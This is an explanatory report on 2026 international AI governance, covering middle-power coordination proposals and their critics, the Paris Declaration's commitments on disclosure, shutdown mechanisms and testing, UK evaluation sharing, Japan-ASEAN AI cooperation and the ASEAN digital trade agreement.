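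Critics object that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make leaving early attractive. They also think a superpower that expects superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The proposal's supporters concede that their first version didn't address pressure on individual members, and they suggest very heavy penalties for leaving. But they ultimately rely on members' conviction, arguing that a government would be hard to buy off if it expects an American superintelligence to destroy its country's independence even if all goes well.

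Heavy penalties would help after the agreement took effect but discourage countries from signing it in the first place. The appeal to conviction is stronger in principle, since a country that expects to lose its independence won't give up the agreement for lower tariffs. But few governments appear to expect that, and an election could replace one that does. On timing, supporters respond that economic measures might slow the superpowers and give middle powers time to build a military deterrent, which would go far beyond setting a condition on selling chatbots.

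### What governments agreed in 2026

Actual cooperation has been far more modest. Chatham House (March 2026) concluded that the political economy of AI made international coordination "close to impossible" and advised governments to plan for what they could agree after a crisis.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The Hugging Face break-in, which had become known two months earlier, gave the leaders something to react to, but Albanese did not make the Medicare breach public until the day after the call. Mandatory testing could change how developers work, but the call itself created no duty to test anything.

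Some AI developers joined states in signing a declaration in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom among the signatories, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The American and Chinese governments are not on the list, and neither are Google, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers.

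The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. This covers the stage at which the Medicare breach happened, a stage that market rules have trouble reaching. The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation where it is proportionate to the risk, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep this promise without changing anything.

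Governments and companies also agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating models, to publish results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Early copies of the text differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy adds verification to that list, but neither copy creates an inspector or a penalty for breaking a promise.

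The UK AI Security Institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, and Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said in the spring that other countries wanted to learn from it. According to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, Britain planned to share its evaluation methods at a July meeting of such institutes. Kendall added that this should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. Shared methods would let a developer satisfy several governments with one set of tests, making it easier to agree to them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises showed that middle powers are stronger together, but sharing methods doesn't oblige any of them to refuse a model that fails the tests.

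In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) was more optimistic than the March report. It found that other middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate, and urged Britain to help. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain could use its presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to seek global protections against losing control of AI, but that this would need the support of the United States and China. This would differ from collective pressure, because the two countries with the most reason to resist the demand would have to agree to it first.

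Cooperation in Asia has focused on reducing dependence on foreign AI. In January, digital ministers from Japan and the ASEAN countries adopted a statement on safe and trustworthy AI. Jiji Press' *Japan, ASEAN Agree to Cooperate on AI Development* (2026) reports that they agreed to work together on new models and related laws. According to Tuoi Tre News, Japan's minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, told reporters that many countries wanted AI that reflected their own languages and cultures, and a foundation that "avoids excessive reliance on foreign systems". In November the two sides launched a partnership on AI safety and security, which EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026) describes as a search for ways to address new AI vulnerabilities. Neither the January statement nor the November partnership includes any requests to foreign developers.

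ASEAN signed a binding agreement on digital trade in November. Ariffin (2026) reports in *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement* that it will ease the flow of data across borders. It should take effect in mid-May 2027, 180 days after the signing, according to *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026). Depending on its exceptions, the agreement could make it harder for a member to keep data from a developer, because the developer could get the data through another member with looser rules.

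Many middle powers are also joining Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI models. It has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June after France had at first opposed it. Brookings sees this as evidence that countries still default to a framework convened by Washington when they haven't built their own.

None of these agreements legally binds a frontier developer to test, secure or report on its models, but the Paris signatories committed to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The declaration doesn't require countries to coordinate those standards. If Canada, Japan and Britain each recognised the same standard in law and barred models that failed it, though, a developer would have to meet that standard to enter any of the three markets.
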